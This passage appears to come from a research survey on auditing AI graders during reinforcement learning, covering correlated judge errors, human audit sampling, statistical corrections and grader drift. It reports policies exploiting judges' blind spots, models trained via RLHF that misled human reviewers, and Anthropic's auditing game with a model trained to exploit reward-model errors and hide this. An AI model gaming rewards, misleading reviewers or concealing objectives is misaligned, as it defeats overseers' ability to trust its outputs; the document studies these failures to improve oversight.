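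Correcting for chance agreement is harder when one wrong option is especially tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares how often two models give the same wrong answer with how often other models choose that answer to the same question. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs, in a small sample, that GPT and Claude models share confident errors even after allowing for each model's preferred options.

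A corrected figure suggests whether two judges are unusually alike, and so whether replacing one would help. The uncorrected overlap matters more for deciding how much protection the present judge gives, because a wrong answer that every model tends to choose will pass the check even if the two judges are not unusually alike. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

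#### From correlation to missed errors

For graders that choose the better of two responses, researchers usually report the correlation between the graders' errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured it for three leading models from different developers: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each was right on 91–93% of pairs in a standard test, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56.

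If two judges both have error rate ε and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that the second is wrong when the first is wrong is

ε + ρ(1 − ε)

With ε = 0.08 and ρ = 0.56, this is about 60%, so a frozen judge of this kind would miss more than half of the training grader's errors. The table compares it with an independent judge of equal accuracy and with a typical small open-weight judge, assuming that the training grader errs on 8% of pairs. The last two rows use approximate averages from Hossain and colleagues.

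| Frozen judge | Error rate | Correlation with training grader | Training grader's errors it repeats | Disagreements in which the training grader is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, equally accurate | 8% | 0 | 8% | 50% |
| Another leading model | 8% | 0.56 | 60% | 50% |
| Small open-weight model | 34% | 0.07 | 45% | 13% |

The small judge has a very low correlation with the training grader, but it still repeats 45% of the errors because it makes so many of its own. Most of its disagreements are false alarms. Low correlation is therefore useful only if the judge is also accurate.

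Choosing a judge from another developer may not be enough. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different developers and 0.40 within the Gemini family. In *SynthAVE* (2026), where the judges checked product descriptions, the family mattered more, with a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. The safest course is to measure the correlation on the task in question.

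A low average correlation can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues simulated a weakness shared by only some of the judges by reversing the correct labels on selected pairs. Majority decisions became less reliable, but the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel looked more independent. Training can also move the policy's answers towards the errors that judges share. Zhou's trained policy, for example, produced wrong answers that passed judges from other model families. A correlation measured on ordinary answers before training is therefore best treated as a minimum.

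### Judges that favour their relatives

Language models tend to rate their own answers too highly, a bias known as *self-preference*. Developers often respond by using a different model as judge, but Goel and colleagues found that the bias extends to similar models. They had nine judges mark free-text answers from other models without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. A large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%).

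A frozen judge and a policy can also be related through training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each write answers to 30,000 prompts. They trained a student model on each set of answers, then had the three original models compare the students.

Their score measures how much a judge favours its own student. If a student wins 60% of comparisons when its teacher is the judge and 40% when the other teacher is, its average is 50%, and the teacher's figure is 20% higher than that. The score averages this excess over the two students. For students of GPT-4o and Gemini, it depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data:

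| Relationship | Score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the training data | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote the data | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The score for GPT-4o and Llama was close to zero, so the effect was not universal. The score also depended on how the students learned, and fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when they instead learned from the judge's preferences between pairs of answers.

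Asking a judge whether it recognises its student does not help, because the judges did no better than guessing, although a small classifier could tell the three students' answers apart 82% of the time. Much of the bias came from style and formatting. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for one pair from 17.5% to 9.0%.

A developer needs to trace where the policy's and grader's training data came from. A large model that wrote example answers for the policy and also labelled data for the grader is a poor choice of frozen judge, even if it isn't used in the training loop.

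### Adding the second judge to the reward

A second judge can expose the training grader's errors, so using both during training might help. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical rubrics. With a single judge, the policy's HealthBench score depended heavily on the judge, ranging from 0.296 to 0.339, compared with 0.257 for the untrained model.

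Averaging the scores of Gemini and DeepSeek judges gave 0.307, less than the best single judge's score. Ignoring the roughly 5% of answers on which the two disagreed most raised the score to 0.347. A version that also gave more weight to confident judges reached 0.364, but it needed the judges' probabilities, which the researchers collected only from DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini also graded HealthBench, so the 0.364 does not come from a judge kept out of training. On a science test with an answer key, the best ensemble scored 0.412, barely above the best single judge's 0.406.

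Ignoring disputed answers removes errors that only one judge makes and keeps those that both make. The second judge also stops being an independent check, because the policy now trains on its verdicts. Larger panels help only to a limited extent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), the source of the nine-judge panel mentioned in the section on theory, tested how well models judge whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

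### What agreement and disagreement establish

If the training grader's score rises while the frozen judge's score stays level or falls, at least one of them is misjudging the new answers. The training grader is more likely to be wrong, because training rewards the policy for exploiting it. But the policy may also have become more accurate than the frozen judge. Kim and colleagues found that judges underrate models more accurate than themselves, because they mark right answers wrong on questions they would have got wrong themselves. Trusted labels on a sample of the disputed answers can show which one is wrong.

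If both scores rise, the gain is not specific to the training grader. The answers may have improved, or they may have moved into a blind spot that both judges share. They may also have improved while picking up an unwanted feature, as in Hahm and colleagues' experiment.

How much a shared blind spot hides depends on whether the policy changed or only the grader did. Suppose the training grader comes to accept an extra 200 wrong answers in every 1,000. If only the grader has changed, the frozen judge gives the same answers the same scores as before, and the gap between the two pass rates grows by the full 20 points. If instead the policy has replaced 200 answers that the frozen judge rejected with new wrong ones, and the frozen judge accepts 60% of these, its pass rate rises by 12 points and the gap grows by only 8. The developer sees both pass rates rise, which looks like progress. Labelling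 only the answers on which the judges disagree would miss the 120 new wrong answers that both accept.

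## Audits of sampled outputs by people

People who check a sample of the policy's outputs can find errors that the training grader and the frozen judge both accept, if the sample includes outputs on which the two agree. Human review is slow, so a developer must decide which outputs to check and how many. The developer must also find out how many errors the reviewers miss.

### Choosing the sample

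A random sample of all outputs is the safest choice because it doesn't depend on a guess about where the errors are, but reviewers then spend part of their time on outputs the grader has already rejected. Sampling accepted outputs finds false acceptances faster. In the first section's example of 1,000 answers, 80 wrong answers pass at the start of training, which is 8% of all answers and 12% of the accepted ones. A few rejected outputs still belong in the audit, since a grader can also degenerate by rejecting good work.

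Errors are often even more common among outputs on which two graders disagree. After the grader in the example loosens, it accepts 850 answers, of which 280 are wrong. Suppose a frozen judge rejects 150 of those 850, and 120 of the 150 are wrong. The other 160 wrong answers are among the 700 that both graders accept, so people who label only the disputed answers would miss all 160.

Developers can also check the outputs that differ most from those of earlier checkpoints, for example by comparing their embeddings. Suppose a new kind of answer makes up 5% of outputs and a fifth of these answers have a certain fault, so the fault affects 1% of all outputs. To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault, reviewers would need to check 14 answers of the new kind, or 299 drawn at random from all outputs. This approach doesn't help if the faulty answers look like the old ones.

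#### Weighting unequal samples

A sample that favours suspicious outputs exaggerates the error rate unless the developer corrects for it. Suppose reviewers label 100 of the 150 disputed answers and find 80 errors, then label 70 of the 700 undisputed ones and find 16. Pooling the labels gives 96 errors in 170, or 56%. The correction is to weight each label by one divided by its chance of selection. A disputed label then stands for 1.5 answers and an undisputed one for 10:

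(80 × 1.5 + 16 × 10) / 850 = 280 / 850 = 33%

Weighting an audit sample to represent all outputs works only if every output has some chance of selection. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) compares several ways to choose texts for human labelling. One selects the texts on which the model is least confident, so confident mistakes are never selected and weighting cannot account for them. Another predicts where the model will be wrong and samples in proportion to the predicted error, but draws 10% of the sample uniformly at random. The uniform part matters most for detecting a blind spot shared by the policy and the grader, because a confident grader's mistakes may have a low predicted error.

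Large weights also make the estimate noisy. If reviewers had labelled only seven of the undisputed answers, each error they found would have added 100 wrong answers to the estimate.

### How many outputs to check

If a fault occurs in a share *p* of outputs, a random sample of *n* outputs contains no case of it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If reviewers notice the fault only a share *s* of the time, they report no case with probability (1 − *ps*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of at least one report, the sample must satisfy

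*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *ps*)

| Share of outputs with the fault | Share of faults reviewers catch | Outputs to check | Time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | All | 299 | 50 hours |
| 1% | Half | 598 | 100 hours |
| 0.1% | All | 2,995 | 500 hours |
| 0.1% | Half | 5,990 | 1,000 hours |

If reviewers find no faults in *n* outputs, the same formula lets the developer be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 3/*n*, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. Finding no faults in 300 outputs is therefore compatible with a fault rate of nearly 1%. The rate could be nearly 2% if reviewers catch half of the faults, and no sample size gives a limit if they never notice them.

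General loosening of the grader is much easier to detect than a rare fault. In the example, the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 12% to 33%. If reviewers check 100 accepted answers at each checkpoint, they should find about 12 errors at the first and 33 at the second. That difference is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Comparing the error rates that reviewers report at two checkpoints assumes that they are equally good at catching errors at both. If they catch 80% of the errors at the first checkpoint and only 30% at the second, they will report an error rate of about 10% both times when the true rate has risen from 12.5% to about 33%.

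Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, propose an alternative to plain random sampling for very rare failures. As the model writes, their method repeatedly shifts effort towards partial outputs that seem more likely to end in the failure. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) instead ranks prompts by their priority for further sampling. Both methods need a way to recognise the failure, so they suit known faults better than a blind spot that nobody has described.

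### Combining human labels with grader scores

A developer may have a few hundred human labels and many thousands of grader scores. *Prediction-powered inference* combines them by subtracting the grader's average error, measured on the labelled outputs, from its pass rate on all outputs:

estimated accuracy = pass rate − average of (grader's verdict − human verdict)

Suppose the grader passes 85% of 10,000 answers. People label a random sample of 200 and pass 118 (59%), while the grader passes 168 (84%) of the same 200. The difference of 25 points is an estimate of how much the grader's pass rate overstates accuracy. Subtracting it from 85% gives an estimated accuracy of 60% for the full set.

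Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is unbiased even with a poor grader, provided that the labelled outputs are a random sample of the scored ones. A poor grader only makes the estimate less precise. A refined version, PPI++, limits this loss of precision by giving the grader's scores less weight when they track the human labels poorly. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that combining *n* human labels with plentiful grader scores gives at most the precision of *n*/(1 − *r*²) human labels used alone, where *r* is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the truth.

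In the 1,000-answer example, *r*² falls from 0.59 to 0.12 as the grader loosens. At the start, 200 human labels combined with the grader's scores give an estimate as precise as about 490 human labels alone would. Later, they match only about 227, so the developer loses most of the benefit of the grader's scores when a good estimate matters most.

Dorner and colleagues also prove that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, its scores can at best halve the number of human labels needed. In their experiments, the number fell by more than half only when leading models judged much weaker ones. A policy that grades itself is unlikely to meet that condition. They also show that high agreement offers little protection against bias, since a judge that matches the truth on 90% of outputs can still misstate the model's accuracy by 10 points in either direction.

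Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, tested such corrections on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They treated a random 10% of the votes, between 41 and 49 in each comparison, as the human labels and repeated the draw 1,000 times. In some comparisons, the 90% confidence interval computed from raw judge scores never contained the true win rate. The PPI++ interval contained it about as often as it should.

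That interval was still 27 to 30 points wide. The human labels alone would have given an interval about 25 points wide by the standard formula, so judges this weak saved little or no labelling.

#### Reusing old labels

An older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, uses the grader's true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR):

accuracy = (pass rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this estimator, with a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both error rates. In one of their examples, about 200 labelled outputs were enough for an interval narrower than 10 points. They suggest labelling about ten right and ten wrong outputs first, then more of whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty.

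The estimator remains valid when the policy's accuracy changes, as long as the grader's two error rates stay the same. Joint training can change those rates, so labeling one set of outputs and reusing the measured rates for every later checkpoint can give badly wrong estimates. At the start of the 1,000-answer example, the formula correctly gives (0.65 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 60%. After the grader has loosened, the old error rates give (0.85 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 87%. The true accuracy is still 60%, so the corrected figure is further from the truth than the raw pass rate of 85%.

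*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports the same kind of failure in a comparison of two real models on biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. When the correction used one set of error rates for both models, it made Gemma look 33 points worse under one judge and 22 points worse under another, and neither confidence interval included zero. The judges were much better at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers for Qwen than for Gemma. For the first judge, TPR − FPR was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's.

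PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly showed Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 13 to 15 points. Fiedler recommends reporting both error rates for each model, with confidence intervals, and drawing a weaker conclusion when those rates look poor. Two checkpoints of one policy can differ in the same way two models do, so each audited checkpoint needs its own labels.

### When people approve wrong answers

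These corrections all treat the human verdict as correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training can make that assumption fail. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which usually uses a reward model as the grader.

The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answer, and another to write programs. They rewarded the second model when its programs passed the two simplest tests, a choice meant to imitate how people check code. Reviewers judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The false-positive rates in the table come from problems the model got wrong both before and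 after training.

| Task and source of reward | Change in human approval | False-positive rate before | False-positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on verdicts about similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

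Accuracy hardly changed. Reviewers checking programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. Some wrong programs passed every test a reviewer wrote. In a pilot, reviewers had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the training reward and the human check had nearly the same weakness. The programs had also become harder to read, so reviewers relied more on their tests.

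Wen and colleagues warn that developers who read a few examples could be misled in the same way. They also tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The probe detected flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but did little better than chance on their own model.

#### A disputed experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found that the policy in the question-answering experiment received only the start of each story. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

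They repeated the version with the general reward model, using a newer policy model, the full stories and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. When they went back to the shortened stories, the new model learned little but still did not show the original failure, so the newer model or the other changes may also have mattered. They did not repeat the human study.

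According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defend the limited information as realistic for human evaluation. The criticism substantially weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces this effect, but reviewers still missed more errors after training. The flawed set-up could also plausibly lead to silent collusion, because the policy could learn to be convincing even though neither it nor the grader had the information to tell right answers from wrong ones.

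Later work suggests a similar problem but doesn't establish how common it is. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but it also increased all four kinds of misleading language the study measured, including unverified claims. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that a model trained to persuade produced more obvious fabrications and became worse at recognising them. Such a model would be a poor grader of its own work, but a reviewer with access to the evidence might still catch the fabrications.

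### Testing the reviewers

Developers can measure what reviewers miss by adding outputs with planted faults to the audit, mixed with otherwise similar outputs that are sound. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) uses this design with AI reviewers, which check answers that may cite a clause no longer in force. A fault counts as caught only if the reviewer names the outdated clause and gives the right reason. The score is the share of faults caught minus the share of matched correct answers wrongly flagged.

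Reviewers' results on planted faults can also be used to correct the audit's estimate of the fault rate. Suppose reviewers flag 35 of 50 planted faults and 5 of 50 sound outputs, so they catch 70% of faults and raise false alarms on 10% of sound work. If they flag 30% of the policy's accepted answers, the estimated share with faults is (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 33%. With only 50 planted faults, the 70% could easily be off by 13 points either way, so the corrected rate is uncertain too.

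Planted faults may differ from those the policy produces, so developers can also reuse real errors from recent checkpoints, or have experts recheck, without a time limit, a random sample of outputs that ordinary reviewers approved. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the correct answers to the reading questions came from three to five people with no time limit. Reviewers limited to three minutes approved more than 40% of wrong answers even before training.

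Reviewers should not see the grader's score or know which checkpoint wrote an output, and outputs from different checkpoints should arrive in random order. Otherwise, the effects of reviewers' expectations, practice or fatigue on their ratings could be mistaken for a change in the policy.

Reviewers also need tools that differ from the training grader's. If a program has learned to pass simple tests, they need harder tests or a trusted solution to compare it with. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that checking is the only way to tell a sourced answer from one that merely looks sourced, and that people collecting preference data usually skip this step. Reviewers who have no time to look up references will approve both kinds of answer.

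A fixed list of questions can miss a fault that nobody anticipated, so reviewers should also record general impressions. In the experiment at Meta and Yale, unstructured reading exposed misleading text that three AI judges had missed. Some of OpenAI's testers also thought an update to GPT-4o was slightly off before its release.

### Anthropic's auditing game

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether auditors could find the cause of a model's faults as well as the faults themselves. One team trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden defect, and four other teams who knew nothing about the defect investigated the model (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*).

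The first team wrote synthetic documents describing 52 invented errors of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. After training on these documents, the model learned to exploit 47 of the errors for reward. It then began to exploit the other five, although it had never been rewarded for doing so. It had therefore learned a general tendency to exploit the errors the documents described. The team also trained it not to reveal this tendency when questioned.

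To succeed, a team had to trace the strange behaviour to the invented errors and identify more than 90% of them. Some teams could use sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features people can interpret.

| Team | Access | Found the cause | Total hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Yes | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Yes | 31 |
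| 3 | Weights and training data, no sparse autoencoders | Yes | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | No | More than 70 |

The hours given for the successful teams are the time they took to find the synthetic documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the pretraining documents they received. Team 1's only researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviour and looked at which internal features became active. One of these features led to the documents. Team 3 found them by searching for an invented name from a training example. Its conversations with the model had already turned up mentions of reward models and an Oxford study, which would also have led to the documents.

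Team 4 also noticed strange behaviour, but identified less than 15% of the exploited errors and never found their common cause. Without access to the data, it could not rule out that training had taught the model each behaviour separately. This seriously limits audits of outputs alone, although four teams of different sizes and backgrounds are too few to compare methods confidently.

The game was unusual in that the model had been trained to hide its tendency, which made the auditors' task harder, and in that documents stated the reward model's errors outright, which made the task easier for teams with data access. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that some of the methods may work less well when a behaviour comes from many small influences.

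Silent collusion would leave no document describing the blind spot. The closest equivalent is the record of which outputs earned high rewards and which entered the grader's training data as correct. Auditors with access to that record can check a sample of those labels directly and may find the mistake the grader learned from.

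## Measurements of grader drift and calibration during training

A developer can keep audited outputs with their human labels and have later versions of the grader rescore the outputs. The developer can also use the labels to check whether the grader's confidence in an answer still matches the probability that the answer is right.

### Calibration on current outputs

Many graders return the probability that an answer is correct rather than a yes-or-no verdict. If such a grader is calibrated, 70% of the answers it scores at 0.7 are correct. To check this, a developer groups labelled answers by score and plots the share of correct answers in each group against the group's average score. On this *reliability curve*, a calibrated grader's points lie on the diagonal, while an overconfident grader's fall below it.

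*Expected calibration error* (ECE) reduces the curve to one number. *SWE-RM* (2025), which presents a reward model for software-engineering agents, computes it as

ECE = sum over groups of (group's share of all answers) × |share right − average score|

The table gives invented results for 100 answers at two points in training.

| Grader's score | Early: answers | Early: right | Later: answers | Later: right |
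|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 (80%) | 80 | 52 (65%) |
| 0.6 | 30 | 15 (50%) | 15 | 6 (40%) |
| 0.2 | 20 | 5 (25%) | 5 | 2 (40%) |

The early ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.09, and the later ECE is 0.24. Accuracy is 60% both times. ECE ignores the direction of the error, so the developer should also subtract the accuracy from the average score. This difference, which is the judge–truth gap for a grader that gives probabilities, grows from 0.07 to 0.22. *SWE-RM* notes that miscalibration directly affects training, because the size of each policy update depends on the score.

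A grader can have a low ECE without being useful. If it gave every answer in the table a score of 0.6, its ECE would be zero, but its scores would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* therefore relies mainly on measures such as the Brier score, the average squared difference between the grader's probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The constant grader's Brier score is 0.24, and a perfect grader's is 0.

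The same paper measured calibration on 25,600 answers that the policy wrote during training. The reward had an ECE of 0.074 and a Brier score of 0.077, compared with 0.141 and 0.106 for an ordinary judge built on the same base model. This low error was not guaranteed, because the calibration labels came from other models' answers. However, the grader's weights were fixed, and calibration may be harder to maintain in joint training.

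Calibration can also worsen when nothing is wrong with the grader's training. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning makes models overconfident even when the rewards come from a reliable verifier. If the policy and grader share weights, a rising ECE may partly reflect this side effect. A comparison run that uses an answer key as the reward would show how much of the rise comes from it.

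### What a stable anchor set misses

An anchor set cannot reveal grading errors on answers it does not contain. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen policies on GSM8K against several judges with fixed weights and a fixed acceptance threshold. With the smaller policy and a three-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the judge's false-positive rate rose from 27% to 86%. The judge accepted 57% of answers to separate test problems at the start and 91% after 150 steps, while the policy's accuracy on those problems fell from 33% to 25%. Because the judge never changed, its scores on an anchor set would have been the same at every checkpoint.

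Many of the accepted answers were fluent solutions with a single error. For example, a seven-billion-parameter judge accepted a solution in which the larger policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

An anchor set is better suited to detecting changes in the grader itself. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, used one to monitor the judge of a deployed product, where the judge's owner may replace the model without notice. The monitor re-scored one of 200 human-labelled anchors for every five new items. When one Gemini model replaced another, it detected the change in all 60 simulated runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on a second. With 50 anchors and a quarter as many re-scorings, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. Stable scores on a small anchor set are therefore weak evidence even for the absence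 of grader drift.

Averages can also hide changes in individual scores, so developers should compare anchor scores answer by answer. After the Gemini replacement, the average correctness score on the first dataset changed by less than 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale, but only 70% of individual scores stayed the same.

None of this replaces fresh labels on current outputs. If a developer labels and keeps a new sample at each checkpoint, every sample can serve as an anchor set for later graders.

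### Scoring old and new outputs with both graders

Stored samples also let a developer measure grader drift and answer drift together. The developer saves the grader's weights early in training, has people identify bad outputs from that point and from a later one, and has the graders from both points score both sets. This gives four false-positive rates. The rates below are invented to show two patterns.

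| | Mostly grader drift: old bad outputs | Mostly grader drift: new bad outputs | Mostly answer drift: old bad outputs | Mostly answer drift: new bad outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old grader | 20% | 25% | 20% | 65% |
| New grader | 60% | 70% | 22% | 70% |

In both patterns, the false-positive rate that matters for training rises from 20% (old grader, old outputs) to 70% (new grader, new outputs). In the first pattern, changing only the grader adds 40 points on the old outputs and 45 on the new ones, while changing only the outputs adds 5 points under the old grader and 10 under the new one. Grader drift therefore accounts for 80–90% of the rise. In the second pattern, changing only the grader adds 2 to 5 points, so answer drift accounts for nearly all of the rise. With a fixed grader, as in Wang's experiment, the two rows would be identical.

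The first pattern also contains a small interaction, because the new outputs gain 10 points under the new grader but only 5 under the old one. A large difference would suggest that the policy and grader had adapted to each other.

The sample must be large enough to distinguish the difference from chance. With 100 bad outputs in each set, the 5-point difference under the old grader has a standard error of about 6 points and could be chance, but the 40-point difference is too large to be chance.

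#### When an improvement looks like drift

A grader can appear to become more lenient because it has become more accurate than the labels. For example, the rule-based checker used by Hong and colleagues rejected many right answers. If those rejections served as labels, a better grader would accept more of the correct solutions labeled wrong, and its measured false-positive rate would rise. Experts should recheck a sample of the outputs on which the old and new graders disagree.

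The standard of quality may also have changed. *PEARL* (2026) simulates users whose preferences shift. A reward model that kept learning had an ECE below 0.03, compared with 0.37 to 0.42 for one without updates. Labels collected before the shift would have made the updated model look like the one that had drifted.

A developer without labels who compares only pass rates can't distinguish a grader that has become too lenient from one that has learned to accept unusual right answers, because both pass more outputs. Cross-scoring a set of good outputs distinguishes them, because an improved grader accepts more good outputs and no more bad ones.

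A policy's improvement can look like answer drift, because the errors that remain are often the hardest to spot. Suppose a policy's wrong answers fall from 400 in 1,000 to 100, while an unchanged grader's false-positive rate rises from 20% to 50%. The grader then accepts 50 wrong answers, down from 80. Interpreting the false-positive rate therefore also requires knowing the policy's accuracy.

### Self-confirming reward loops

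Tan and colleagues introduced three measures of what goes wrong when a model's own answers determine its reward:

- **Noise** is the average distance between the reward an answer receives and the reward it should have received.
- **Coupling** is 1 minus the average distance between the reward used and the reward that the policy's own judgement would have given. At 1, the reward simply repeats the policy's opinion.
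- **Skew** is the amount of under-reward divided by the amount of over-reward, minus the ratio expected if errors struck right and wrong answers equally often. A negative value means a tilt towards over-reward.

For example, if 70% of answers are right and the grader is equally likely to misgrade right and wrong answers, under-reward would be 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 times as common as over-reward. If the grader instead wrongly rejects 5% of all answers and wrongly accepts 10%, the actual ratio is 0.05/0.10 = 0.5, so the skew is 0.5 − 2.33 = −1.83.

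The experiments varied noise, skew and coupling separately by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on synthetic arithmetic problems and corrupting rewards that were initially correct. Flipping rewards at random changed the noise. Flipping more rewards in one direction than the other changed the skew while the noise stayed constant. Tying the rewards to the policy's current predictions changed the coupling.

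More noise slowed learning and lowered the final accuracy, and beyond a certain level training collapsed. At equal noise levels, over-reward did more harm than under-reward because it reinforces wrong answers. Coupling strengthened whichever answer the policy already gave most often, so it helped on problems where that answer was right and hurt on the others.

Another experiment corrected reward errors in ordinary majority-vote training. Final accuracy was 57.6% with no corrections, 66.6% with a tenth of the false positives corrected, 83.1% with half corrected, and 96.0% with all corrected. Correcting every false negative raised it only to 74.8%. This difference may arise because there were more false positives to correct, so the equal-noise experiment is better evidence that false positives do more harm than false negatives. Both results suggest that a developer with few labels should check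 accepted answers first.

Coupling can be measured without true answers, unlike noise and skew, but it is hard to interpret without them. A majority vote always has a coupling of 1, whether the majority is right or wrong. In the arithmetic runs, rewards from a language-model judge were less coupled overall than majority-vote rewards, yet the resulting policy reached only 48.3%, compared with 57.4% under majority voting. The judge's coupling could still have been high on the wrong answers specifically, and checking this requires an answer key.

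### Signs in the training log

Some warning signs, such as the self-internalization gap, need few or no labels, but each can also appear in a healthy run. The most obvious is a rising acceptance rate, which is also what a developer hopes to see. The acceptance rate is more informative when measured on outputs that cannot be right. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) did this without human labels by separating a judge's verdicts on Python programs according to whether Python could parse them. For a policy trained on a judge's verdicts, the judge approved 60.6% of the programs that could not be parsed, and these made up 59.5% of everything it approved. A fault in the software that extracts the program from the answer could produce a false alarm, so it must be ruled out.

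Accuracy on the policy's training samples can overstate how much the policy has improved. Wang found that it rose in 11 of 12 pairings of policy and judge, although accuracy on test problems did not clearly improve in any. In two runs checked closely, accuracy on randomly sampled test answers had risen by 13 and 23 points after 50 steps, but accuracy when the policy always chose its most likely next word had risen by only 0.4 and 3.5 points. The policies were mostly giving their preferred answers more consistently. Runs with rewards based on the correct answers showed the same early effect, so the effect alone is not a sign of exploitation.

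Changes in length and wording are similarly ambiguous. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) trains the policy and the grader in one set of added weights. It tracks answer length and the policy's distance from the original model. It treats a sharp drop in length as a sign that the short answers used in grading are distorting the programs, but notes that shorter programs are not harmful in themselves.

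#### Loss of reward spread

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, trained one model to write both answers and the rubrics for scoring them. When every answer to a prompt earns the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. The share of such prompts was between 27% and 32% up to step 800, then reached 44% at step 1,000. The average score on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 to 61.0 over the second half of training.

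Equal rewards can mean that the answers are nearly identical or that the rubric cannot distinguish them. Chen and colleagues tell these cases apart by measuring how much the answers vary in wording and meaning. If varied answers receive equal scores, the system attributes this to the rubric and uses those answers to train a better one. The equal scores may still be correct, since an answer key also gives equal rewards when the answers to a prompt are all right or all wrong.

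A healthy-looking spread in a grader's scores may be noise. *When Rubrics Fail* (Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge of clothing images that could list no errors in one image and seventeen in a nearly identical one. Scoring the same output several times shows how much of the spread comes from the judge's inconsistency.

#### Outputs without a score

When a judge's reply contains no readable score, the way the software handles it can distort the results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes an automatic optimiser that replaced a judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, so the software recorded every score as 3 out of 5. The average error against reference ratings fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system chose the broken prompt.

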